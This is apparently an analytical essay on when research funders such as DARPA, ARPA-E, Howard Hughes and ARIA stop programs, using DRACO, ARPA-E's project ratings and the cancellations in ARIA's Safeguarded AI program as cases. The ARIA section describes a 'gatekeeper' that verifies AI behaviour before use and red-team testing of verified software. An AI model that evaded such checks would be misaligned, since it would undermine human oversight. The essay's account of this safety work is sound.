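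Other programs survived missing their dates, so lateness alone is not enough to end a DARPA program. Aurora was also building the X-65, an experimental aircraft for testing control by jets of air. Kent told McDonald, in *Aurora Flight Sciences co-invests with DARPA on X-65 aircraft*, that DARPA paused the work in early 2025 because of cost and schedule risks. Work restarted in August after Aurora agreed to contribute some of its own money, with a first flight planned for late 2027, two years late. LongShot, an uncrewed aircraft designed to be dropped from another plane and fire its own missiles, was supposed to fly in December 2023. Breaking Defense's *LongShot program eyes new target for early flight tests* reported in February 2026 that DARPA was aiming for the end of 2026 at the earliest.

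### DRACO and the changed case for a nuclear rocket

DARPA also ended the Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations (DRACO) in 2025, but gave different reasons. The program aimed to fly a nuclear thermal rocket, in which a reactor heats a propellant such as liquid hydrogen and the hot gas provides thrust. Such an engine uses propellant more efficiently than a chemical rocket. DARPA began the program in 2020. NASA joined in 2023 to develop the engine and committed up to $300 million. The two agencies hoped to launch as soon as 2027.

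The public learned of DRACO's cancellation from NASA's budget request at the end of May 2025. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, then explained it in a talk that Breaking Defense reported in *DARPA's DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025). He said the program's two underlying assumptions had weakened. One was that launches would remain expensive, which makes saving propellant valuable. The other was that nuclear thermal propulsion was the best option. Later analysis favored nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates electricity for the engines and anything else on board.

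The argument about launch costs is only partly convincing. According to figures Winchell gave in a 2026 talk, described in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026), putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $85,000 in 1980 and about $1,400 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, two years before DRACO began, so most of that fall had already happened. The main change during the program was the prospect of a further fall, to between $100 and $400, with newer rockets such as SpaceX's Starship. When DARPA cancelled DRACO, Starship was still exploding in many of its tests.

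According to The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*, McHenry also said that testing the engine on the ground would have meant paying to improve other agencies' facilities, and that DARPA had probably underestimated the risks and challenges of launching a reactor. The stated reasons for cancelling DRACO were therefore mostly that the case for building it had changed, made worse by obstacles that DARPA should have foreseen. McHenry did not say that the engine had failed a test.

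Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official, told an industry event that DRACO was easier to give up once it ran into trouble because "nobody was asking for it", according to The Space Review. DARPA had given a similar reason in 2018 for cancelling another Aurora aircraft, the LightningStrike. Aviation Week reported that the agency cited the lack of a military partner and growing commercial interest.

A kill criterion could have covered the change in the case for DRACO better than it could have covered the competitors that overtook ALASA, DARPA's air-launched rocket. The analysis behind DRACO must have been based on an assumed launch price. DARPA could have agreed to repeat that analysis each year and end the program if DRACO's advantage fell below a set amount. To do so, DARPA would also have had to decide how much weight to give a rocket that didn't yet work.

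### What a 70 percent miss rate means

Winchell, who oversees more than 280 programs, told the September conference that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs don't meet their metrics. He didn't explain whether a program counts as a miss if it falls short on one metric out of ten, or whether he meant targets during the program or at its end. It's also unclear from the figure how many of the programs DARPA stopped, since missing targets doesn't always end the work. In GALE, for example, BBN's team continued after missing three of its four Chinese targets in one phase.

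"Failure is really not the right word," Winchell said. "It's iteration." A director has an interest in saying this, but he has some good examples. One type of atomic clock needed four successive DARPA efforts before a company could take it over. The first thirteen flights of Discoverer, the cover name for an early spy satellite program, failed or carried no payload. The fourteenth, in August 1960, photographed the Soviet Union. A strict limit on failed flights would have ended one of the most valuable intelligence programs of the Cold War.

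Whether a program misses its target also depends on how hard the target was, so DARPA could lower its miss rate by setting easier targets. A manager who promises a tenfold improvement and achieves a threefold one has missed, but that result may be worth far more than a promised 10 percent improvement, which managers will usually deliver.

Another way to judge programs is to count how many reach a user. Richardson (2001) did this in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a study by the Potomac Institute, a policy research organization, under a contract with DARPA. His team identified 18 new programs from fiscal 1991 and determined whether each one had passed on a product, failed or was still in development. Twelve of the 18 (67 percent) had transitioned, meaning that a product went into a military system in use or a major one under development.

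That is far above the 18 to 25 percent that the team expected from a study of commercial products, but 1991 may have been an unusual year. Half of the 18 programs were consortia with industry or efforts meant to put technology into use. Seven of those nine transitioned, compared with five (56 percent) of the other nine. The 1991 products also had less impact on average than DARPA's other products of the 1990s, which suggests that the programs took fewer risks. But the team's earlier list of the decade's transitions had included only half of the twelve programs that transitioned, so DARPA may have been missing many of its successes.

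Richardson's figure and Winchell's can both be right, because a program can clearly miss a target and still produce something the military wants. If the figures applied to the same 100 programs, 67 would transition and 70 would miss their metrics, so at least 37 would do both. The 37 is only illustrative, since the figures are more than 30 years apart and the older one covers only 18 programs.

Later auditors could not produce a comparable rate because DARPA defined and tracked transitions too inconsistently. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to determine how many of the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014 had transitioned. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), one program carried the label "follow-on development", but GAO counted it as a failure to transition because its funding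 had ended.

GAO looked closely at ten programs chosen at random. The most important factors in their transitions were demand from the military or industry and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible when a program began. GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular milestone reviews, but the Defense Department declined to require this.

Even a reliable transition rate for completed programs would reveal little about the programs DARPA stopped. DARPA's labels also make it harder to tell which programs those are. On its website, DARPA lists DRACO as "complete", as Nuclear Engineering International points out, although the program's rocket never flew.

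### Why the miss rate cannot settle the matter

Two hypothetical agencies each run 100 programs. At each agency, 70 programs miss their metrics, and the agency stops 30 of them. If all 70 continued, 33 would succeed and 37 would fail. The invented figures below show how much the two agencies' performance could still differ.

| Programs that missed their metrics | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
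| Stopped, and would have failed | 27 | 10 |
| Stopped, but would have succeeded (false stops) | 3 | 20 |
| Continued, and failed (missed stops) | 10 | 27 |
| Continued, and succeeded | 30 | 13 |

Two agencies could both claim a 70 percent miss rate and a willingness to cancel programs, even if one is good at choosing what to stop and the other is terrible at it. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what became of the ideas they stopped.

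This is difficult because a stopped idea usually loses its money and its team, so its later failure doesn't prove that the agency was right. A later success is better evidence, but it can take a long time, as it did with speech recognition. For Liberty Lifter, the most informative result would be someone else building a large aircraft by shipyard methods and getting it certified. Regent Craft, a company in Rhode Island, is developing an electric seaglider with $15 million from the Marine Corps, but its craft is much smaller, so its success would be weak evidence on whether DARPA should have built its own.

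## ARPA-E and Howard Hughes: evidence on stopping projects and tolerating failure

DARPA has let very few outsiders see its internal records, so nobody can say how often it stops the wrong programs. Its younger counterpart at the US Department of Energy, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), has been more open. The researchers Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined its files on individual projects, including those that were cut short. Their findings mostly support letting staff end projects early. The best evidence for patience comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives biomedical scientists long appointments and tolerates early failure.

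### How ARPA-E rates and ends projects

Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency had about 15 program directors on three-year terms and a budget of about $280 million a year, a tenth of DARPA's. Its programs have numerical goals. For example, Azoulay and colleagues describe a 2010 grid electricity storage program that accepted only teams projecting a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

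Each ARPA-E team agrees on its own milestones with the program director. The average award is $2.3 million, and projects typically run two to three years. The law requires go/no-go milestones and requires program directors to recommend changing or ending projects when necessary. The agency's director makes the final decisions on funding.

Every quarter, the team reports its progress and the program director gives the project a color. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a major go/no-go milestone and may not recover. Goldstein and Kearney analyzed these ratings for the National Academies and found that 55 percent were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

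| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating three months later. Some projects were rated red for several quarters in a row and still ran to full term. ARPA-E had no fixed rule for ending projects, and the National Academies defended this. If projects had to end after two red quarters in a row, a program director might have to stop a good one because its lead scientist had been ill for a few months.

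Some of these recoveries may not reflect better work. When a team misses a milestone, the program director may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the agency's database doesn't flag edits to existing milestones. A project could therefore go from red to yellow because the work improved or because the director relaxed its milestones, and the ratings don't show which.

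The National Academies report that ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. The 440 probably includes projects that were still running, because elsewhere the National Academies count only 234 projects completed by the end of 2015, out of 471 begun. If 234 is the right total, the termination rate was about 11 percent. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cited news reports of 21 cancellations among more than 400 projects, which is close to the lower rate.

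All but three of the terminated projects were rated red in their last quarter. But 39 percent of projects were rated red at least once, so even if the higher termination rate is right, ARPA-E ended only about one in four of the projects ever rated red. As in DARPA's GALE translation program, officials could end the work after a missed target but didn't have to.

ARPA-E's records also provide weak evidence against DARPA's suggestion that new managers are quicker to cut the work they inherit. Seventy percent of ARPA-E's projects had at least one change of program director. Goldstein and Kearney found no relationship between such a change and early termination, after adjusting for the type of organization, the initial award and the planned length. But with only 25 terminations, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a project that ends early also has less time to change directors.

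### More extensions than cuts

In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) examined the choices ARPA-E's staff had once a project was under way. Staff could abandon the project, or cut or expand its budget or timeline. They made such changes often, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early, while highly rated projects were likely to get more money.

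Staff expanded projects more often than they cut them, and the average project gained $0.2 million and half a year. Although the agency had unusual power to stop research, it used its discretion mostly to give researchers more time. Many of these extensions were probably sensible, but extending a deadline is also an easy way to put off an unpleasant decision.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that, among projects that ended up at a similar size, those that had shrunk were less likely to produce short-term research outputs. For example, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would probably produce less than one that was always meant to cost $2 million. The staff may have correctly identified weak projects and cut them, but the cuts may also have disrupted sound work, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

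The study also can't show how often termination was a mistake, because nobody knows what the terminated projects would have achieved with the rest of their money. The program director who rated a project also recommended whether to end it, so red ratings and terminations are linked partly because both reflect the same person's opinion.

To measure how often it ends projects that would have succeeded, ARPA-E could continue a few projects, chosen at random, that it would otherwise have ended. At the average award, continuing five from the halfway point would cost about $6 million. Collecting enough cases would take years, but even a few clear successes would suggest that the agency was stopping projects too readily.

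### What an option to stop is worth

The general argument for stopping needs only some arithmetic. Suppose a project costs 1 now and 4 later, in millions of dollars, and has a 20 percent chance of a payoff of 20. A funder who commits to the whole project can expect to lose money:

0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1

Now suppose that the first phase shows for certain whether the project will work. The funder pays the remaining 4 only if it will:

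0.2 × (20 − 4) − 1 = 2.2

The project's chance of success is unchanged, so the entire improvement of 3.2 comes from an 80 percent chance of saving 4. Economists call this a real option because the funder pays a small amount for the right, but not the obligation, to spend more later.

A real first phase is never this informative. Some projects that would have worked do badly in it, and some doomed projects do well. If *s* is the share of sound projects that pass the first phase and *f* is the share of doomed ones that pass, the expected value is:

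0.2 × *s* × (20 − 4) − 0.8 × *f* × 4 − 1 = 3.2 × (*s* − *f*) − 1

If the test is right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of project, the value falls from 2.2 to 0.92. At 60 percent, the value is −0.36, so the funder shouldn't start. The break-even accuracy is about 66 percent.

A false stop here loses 16 and a missed stop wastes 4, but doomed projects are four times as common as viable ones, so the two kinds of error matter equally. A larger payoff would make false stops matter more. The table compares several tests at the original payoff of 20 and at a payoff of 40.

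| Test after the first phase | Sound projects that pass | Doomed projects that pass | Value if payoff is 20 | Value if payoff is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always continue) | 100% | 100% | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 2.20 | 6.20 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 4.12 |
| Right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | −0.36 | 2.04 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 0.44 | 2.44 |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 0.44 | 4.24 |

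At a payoff of 20, the strict and lenient tests are equally good. At 40, the lenient test is much better, and the strict one is worse than never stopping anything. So a funder hoping for very large payoffs should stop projects only on strong evidence, and should ignore a test that is right just 60 percent of the time.

### Betting on proposals that divide reviewers

The option to stop a project is most valuable when the project could turn out either very well or very badly, because the funder can avoid much of the loss. A funder with this option can therefore choose more uncertain projects. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, which outside reviewers had scored from 1 to 5, and found signs that ARPA-E did so.

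Proposals with an average score one point higher were 19 percentage points more likely to be selected. But among proposals with the same average, program directors tended to favor those on which reviewers disagreed. For example, they were more likely to choose a proposal with scores of 5 and 2 than one with scores of 4 and 3.

The directors seem to have favored proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported, rather than proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Among proposals with at least three reviews, disagreement no longer had a statistically significant effect, but a high top score still helped. A low bottom score did little harm after accounting for the top score. Directors also favored proposals that a reviewer had called "creative" over others with the same average score. Words such as "innovative" and "risky" made no clear difference after accounting for the scores.

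The researchers then looked at 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million. Those that directors had picked despite low average scores did about as well as the rest on publications, patent applications and commercial progress, such as private investment. The one notable exception was that projects with a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a harsh reviewer may sometimes have noticed a real problem. This difference could be due to chance, since it was one of 15 comparisons.

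These results are encouraging for ARPA-E, but the evidence has large gaps. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E rejected would have done with funding. Patents and publications within a few years are also a poor measure of whether a technology will change the energy system. Kearney discloses that he invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies.

Longer-term results are mixed. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) reports on a study in which Goldstein and other colleagues followed 25 startups that won ARPA-E money in 2010. These companies patented at twice the rate of other clean-energy startups, but they did no better as businesses than startups that had never applied. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. The comparison measures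 the combined effect of everything ARPA-E does for a company, including its money and advice, so it is weak evidence about stopping projects.

### Why punishing early failure discourages exploration

The arithmetic above treats a project's chance of success as fixed, but researchers decide what to propose, usually knowing how the funder will judge them. The economist Gustavo Manso published a model of this problem in 2011, in which a researcher can exploit a familiar method or explore a new one that will probably fail but might be much better. Short-term rewards and strict termination work well for exploitation. To encourage exploration, the funder has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

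A simplified example shows why. Suppose a researcher can expect two terms of funding. The familiar method has an 80 percent chance of producing a result worth 1 in each term. The new method produces nothing valuable in the first term, but the researcher finds out whether it works. There is a 30 percent chance that it does, in which case it produces a result worth 5 in the second term. Otherwise the researcher returns to the familiar method. Leaving costs aside, the expected values are:

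familiar method: 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

new method: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.06

If the funder ends the grant of anyone who has no success to report after the first term, a researcher who tries the new method has a 30 percent chance of keeping the grant, compared with 80 percent for the familiar method. Anyone who wants to keep a laboratory open will choose the familiar method. The funder then gets 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44, instead of the 2.06 it could have got by being patient.

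The funder may not notice the loss, because 80 percent of its projects now pass their first review. A high pass rate could mean the funder chooses projects well, or that researchers have stopped proposing difficult ones. University scientists made a similar argument to Congress in 2005 about DARPA's go/no-go reviews.

Manso's argument is also a problem for ARPA-E's defenders. Even if program directors do much of the exploring, as Azoulay and colleagues argue, they can choose only from the proposals that researchers are willing to submit.

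### The Howard Hughes comparison

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested the idea in *Incentives and Creativity* by comparing Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research.

Howard Hughes funds "people, not projects". Its investigators were appointed for five years at a time and could change direction whenever they liked. The first review was fairly lenient, and anyone who failed to win renewal got two more years of declining support. NIH grants had shorter terms and paid for a particular project with deliverables set in advance, and the funding stopped if the grant wasn't renewed.

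Howard Hughes picks scientists it expects to do exceptionally well, so comparing them directly with NIH-funded scientists would be unfair. The economists therefore drew their comparison group from scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed over time, instead of just its level.

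A Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by an estimated 39 percent and their papers in the most-cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent. The investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, so the share of these papers stayed about the same. That share should have fallen if the investigators had simply become more careful or more skilled. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new areas.

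The matching doesn't fully solve the selection problem. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso could adjust for a scientist's published record, but the people who chose the investigators may have known about a promising unpublished result. A scientist close to a breakthrough would have improved under either funder, and comparing changes over time would wrongly attribute that improvement to Howard Hughes.

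The appointment brings prestige and generous funding as well as the freedom and the lenient review. The study is fairly good evidence that this combination works for outstanding biologists, but much weaker evidence that a funder could get the same results just by making its first review easier to pass.

### Stopping projects and keeping people

The evidence from ARPA-E and Howard Hughes conflicts less than it seems to, because ARPA-E ends individual projects while Howard Hughes continues to fund people. Howard Hughes investigators can drop a failing project without asking anyone, and they lose little because their appointment continues. A scientist whose grant covers only one project has more reason to keep going and hope it improves. Secure funding for people may make it easier to stop projects, since the person who knows most about a failing project is no longer afraid to admit that it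 is failing.

ARPA-E's approach can also be fairly gentle on people. If ARPA-E ends a professor's battery project, the professor still has a job and can apply for other grants. But a startup whose only product is a battery may have to close if its project ends. Ending the project then punishes people in the way Manso warns about, even if the funder meant only to judge the technology. BBN's speech team was in a similar position when DARPA's money ended in 1976.

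The evidence also conflicts over when to hold the first serious review. ARPA-E's directors consider a project's future every three months, while Howard Hughes investigators had five years. Quarterly decisions make sense for a battery with a cost target, because a few months of tests can show a lot about whether it will meet the target. They make less sense for a biologist entering a new field, whose first-year results may look similar whether or not the idea is sound. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a review of the biologist's first year may be right only 60 percent of the time, and ending the work on that basis could be worse than having no review.

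A funder could try to get both benefits by stopping projects on firm tests while paying the researchers long enough to start something else. Howard Hughes gave similar support, declining over two years, to investigators who lost their appointments. Neither study tested the combination, so it is unclear how willing investigators would still be to explore if someone else could end their projects.

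## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: part of an alignment program cancelled midway

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), created by an Act of Parliament, is Britain's version of DARPA. Much like DARPA's managers, its programme directors design programs and choose teams. In 2024 ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. In late 2025 it dropped a planned £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, before any of the research under that award had begun. The programme director had concluded that ordinary progress at AI companies would soon provide much of what the award was meant to produce.

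### Checking an AI system before anyone uses it

David Dalrymple, the first program director, set out the plan in a thesis called *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). ARIA has given most of the program's later documents the same title.

Dalrymple started from the limits of testing. Developers often test a model by asking it a fixed set of questions and counting the unsafe answers, or by having skilled people try to provoke bad behavior. These tests can show that a problem exists, but when they find none, developers still know little about how the model would respond to questions nobody asked.

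He wanted a guarantee that covers every starting condition in a defined set, even an infinite one. In simplified form:

for every starting condition *C* in the set: P(unsafe outcome, given *C*) ≤ *p*

People choose the limit *p*. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Nobody can prove such a statement without a precise description of the world in which the system will operate. The plan therefore has several steps:

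1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid. They also write a specification of what counts as unsafe.
2. Developers train an AI system to do the task in a way that makes its behavior easier to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the first one meets the specification, according to the model.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. People don't have to trust the AI that found it, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.
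5. The people affected help decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". In one version, the checks continue during use. The system verifies each action before taking it and switches to a safer backup controller if verification fails or takes too long.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the experts leave something important out of their description of the power grid, a system with a valid safety proof can still be dangerous. Dalrymple proposed having people audit the models and watching for incoming data that don't fit them.

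### Three areas and no stopping rule

ARIA divided the program into three technical areas. Dalrymple tied each one to a skeptical claim that it should disprove.

| Area | Claim to disprove | How ARIA would judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ("scaffolding") | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Agreed software requirements, users' reviews, and how much researchers built on each other's theory |
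| Machine learning | Training AI that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | Benchmarks written by the application teams |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organization keeps one in real use |

The tools area began with 22 theory projects. ARIA then offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). In April 2025, ARIA funded nine small application projects, two of them led from Oxford. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, who lead one of these, told the University of Oxford (2025) that ARIA was "creating space to explore rigorous, formal approaches to AI". ARIA was funding them, so their praise is weak evidence of the program's quality, but it shows why researchers in a small field welcomed the program.

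The thesis set a final test in which AI had to perform better and more robustly than existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Full use in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple didn't specify how much better the AI had to be. He added that success in any one of the three areas would make the program valuable, so by that standard ARIA could cancel two areas and still succeed.

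The main text of the thesis names no result that would end the program or any part of it. It does list open questions, including whether strong enough teams would come forward for the machine-learning area.

Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and AI companies believed. In a later revision of the thesis, he gave a rough illustration, supposing that people at the time expected the safe route to take 30 years of research and deliver 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A successful program would shift those estimates to 13 years and 6 percent, which might make it rational for rivals to agree to take the safe route together. ARIA could have surveyed these beliefs every year and set a date by which they had to change.

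### How ARIA dropped the £18 million award

ARIA wanted a single organization to do all the machine-learning research. It thought the results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it required the organization to be a British nonprofit with excellent security and a board that would decide what to release. Companies and universities could set up such a nonprofit but could not host the work themselves.

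After a request for expressions of interest in early 2025, ARIA split the funding into two phases. The first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on April 2. It offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. ARIA warned that it might "fund zero teams" in the £18 million second phase if it had confidence in none of them.

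The second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on June 25 with a deadline of October 1. Each proposal could spend up to 10 pages on the research and up to 40 on how the organization would run. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA planned to hold interviews in November and fund research from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

The research had four objectives: building models of the world, reasoning with them, verifying safety, and training AI systems that could pass the verification. Applicants had to propose a metric for each objective and measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They then had to predict two years of progress, allowing for general improvements in AI. Their answers would show how much of that progress would happen without ARIA's funding.

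ARIA abandoned the selection. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on November 28, 2025. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, that he would probably choose nobody. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because he expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default".

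Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could depart from the process so late. Then the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

The decision was a smaller change than this suggests, because ARIA had told applicants in April that it might fund nobody. The new part was skipping a competition that would probably have had no winner. This saved reviewers time, but probably didn't save applicants much, since they would have written most of their proposals by then. ARIA had promised results by November 17 and explained its decision publicly 11 days later, although it may have told the applicants earlier.

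A DARPA manager would recognize most of this. The person closest to the work recommended stopping, senior officials agreed immediately, and they acted between phases, before ARIA had committed the large sum.

### Was the work unnecessary?

No written criterion triggered the decision. The closest was ARIA's general rule that a program should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Dalrymple had in effect decided this was no longer true of the machine-learning area. But ARIA applies the rule when it starts a program, and had attached no threshold or review date to it.

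The research had not failed either, because nobody had started it. A funder can stop failing work based on the work's own results, but to stop work that has become unnecessary, it has to look at what other people are doing and predict whether they will finish the job. When Joshua Elliott replaced his DARPA program's old language software with a large language model, he could run both and compare them, whereas Dalrymple had to compare planned research with future AI models.

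His main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The last four or five leading models had all done better than he expected when he designed the program. This is good evidence that AI was improving faster than planned, but only indirect evidence about modeling a power grid or training a provably safe controller.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals, cites more direct evidence from a benchmark on which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus/Rust and 27 percent in Lean. These results support Dalrymple's view on proofs about software, but they don't cover the program's harder targets, which mixed software with physical equipment.

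ARIA's later plans suggest that some of the machine-learning work is still needed. The program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann), says that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes training other networks to produce "certificates", mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. This work resembles part of the cancelled research and now belongs to the tools area. So Dalrymple was probably right about a large part of the machine-learning work, but not all of it.

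AI companies were also not going to provide a secure nonprofit with an independent board, which most of the pages ARIA had asked for were about. This loss probably matters less than it seems to, because ARIA wanted the nonprofit mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, and it would have protected few people if companies were selling similar capabilities to anyone.

Another possible explanation is that the proposals were going to be weak. The conditions were demanding, and Dalrymple had worried in 2024 about finding good teams. In the interview he talked about the falling value of the work and didn't criticize the applicants, but a funder has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation in public. DARPA, for example, first presented the end of Liberty Lifter as a success. ARIA could largely settle the question by publishing the applicants' baselines and forecasts without their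 names.

ARIA could also have based a kill criterion on those forecasts. In June, for example, it could have written: "If the applicants' forecasts show that general AI progress will deliver more than half of the promised improvement on three of the four objectives, the programme director will not make the award." The result would probably have been the same, but outsiders could have checked the reasoning. ARIA could hardly have written a precise rule much earlier, because it was still asking applicants to invent the metrics. But it could have asked for rough forecasts before the first phase, and perhaps saved up to £1 million and a summer of work by several teams.

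Cancelling by mistake risked more harm than making an unnecessary award. An unnecessary award would have wasted up to £18 million, while a mistaken cancellation could leave ARIA with tools that depend on AI capabilities nobody has built, and little time to fund them before the program ends. The design needed the machine-learning area, and the program had no rival team working on it, so Dalrymple was betting that outside companies would build those capabilities.

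### A second cancellation

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled its plan to fund full-scale applications in areas such as energy and transport. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that can do serious harm as well as good.

The original idea was to keep the most powerful AI in a secure facility and let the public use only the narrow, verified products it made. If companies let anyone use powerful AI directly, people who want to misuse it can ignore the verified products, so demonstrating those products does less to reduce the danger.

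The hypothesis that "falsifying" refers to was not one of the three claims Dalrymple had set out to test, and ARIA gives no measure of how available AI had to become to falsify it. The decision is closer to DARPA's cancellation of its nuclear rocket, DRACO, after the assumptions behind it had weakened, than to a failed test.

The second cancellation also makes the first one harder to judge, because full-scale projects on power grids or transport would have shown whether general AI models could replace the research cancelled first. Some evidence may still come from the small application projects, which ARIA allowed to finish. One of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and is now building and testing AI tools with companies.

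ARIA treated the researchers it had already hired fairly gently. It left contracts in the tools area unchanged and considered extensions for the best application teams. Both cancellations affected funding it had planned but not yet awarded.

### The 2026 plan

Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Ammann took over as programme director. In her thesis, published in May 2026, she gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools area. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers, so the program would now try to make society more resilient to AI's dangers.

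The second reason is more serious, because that agreement was the program's original route to making advanced AI safe. It is also less well supported, because Ammann cites measurements of AI capabilities for the first reason but none for the second. The survey that ARIA could have run on the beliefs in Dalrymple's thesis would have been useful here.

The tools are meant to let many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel while people concentrate on whether the specifications are right. ARIA wants to try this first on cybersecurity, and cites DARPA's HACMS program as evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple was already suggesting a verified firewall before she took over, though ARIA had chosen her by then, so the change was not simply her doing.

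The obstacle is the amount of expert labor that verification takes. According to ARIA, experts needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines. At that rate, three people working for six weeks could verify about 120 lines. ARIA is betting that AI can make verification much faster.

In May 2026 it offered £20 million for teams to build and verify important security software in eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building, then a "red team" spends a week trying to break the result. In the last week the builders study the attacks and agree on a new target with ARIA. The red team can watch the work throughout but can't belong to the same organization as the builders.

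This testing is better than anything in the 2024 thesis. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle also had frequent deadlines, and its engineers tuned the truck to a road they knew. Tuning software to an independent team's attacks is harder. But six weeks is short, and may lead teams to pick small components they know they can finish.

The success measures remain loose. Ammann defines success as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on important systems, and the tools that make those demonstrations possible. For each project, ARIA will consider nine factors, including how precise the specification is, how the software holds up under attack and whether anyone is likely to adopt it, but it sets no minimum for any of them. It also plans to keep adjusting what counts as ambitious as AI improves, which is sensible in a fast-moving field but makes it hard to show that a project has fallen short.

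A successful attack likewise leads to a review and a new target, and the call doesn't specify how many failures would end a project. But ARIA negotiates milestones with each team before signing, so individual agreements may be stricter.

The interim milestone ARIA plans after the first three sprints is a natural point for a kill criterion. It should come around February 2027 for teams that started on September 1, 2026. ARIA could agree to end a project then if the red team has broken a supposedly proven property in all three sprints, or if the team is not verifying code at least ten times as fast as the people who verified seL4. The speed test would need to account for the code's difficulty, since a fixed speed would reward teams for verifying easy programs.

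ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. It still accepts proposals and reviews them every quarter, but may make no awards in a given round, according to its funding page. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which of the program's projects ended early. By August 2026, ARIA had marked seven of the 22 theory projects as "Closed", a label that could cover both projects that finished on time and ones that ARIA stopped.

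ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned in September 2026 after joining the AI company Anthropic, and members of Parliament wanted to know how the conflict of interest had been cleared (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Dalrymple's account of the 2025 decision doesn't mention Clifford. But an agency that cancels research because companies will do it anyway needs decision-makers with no stake in those companies.

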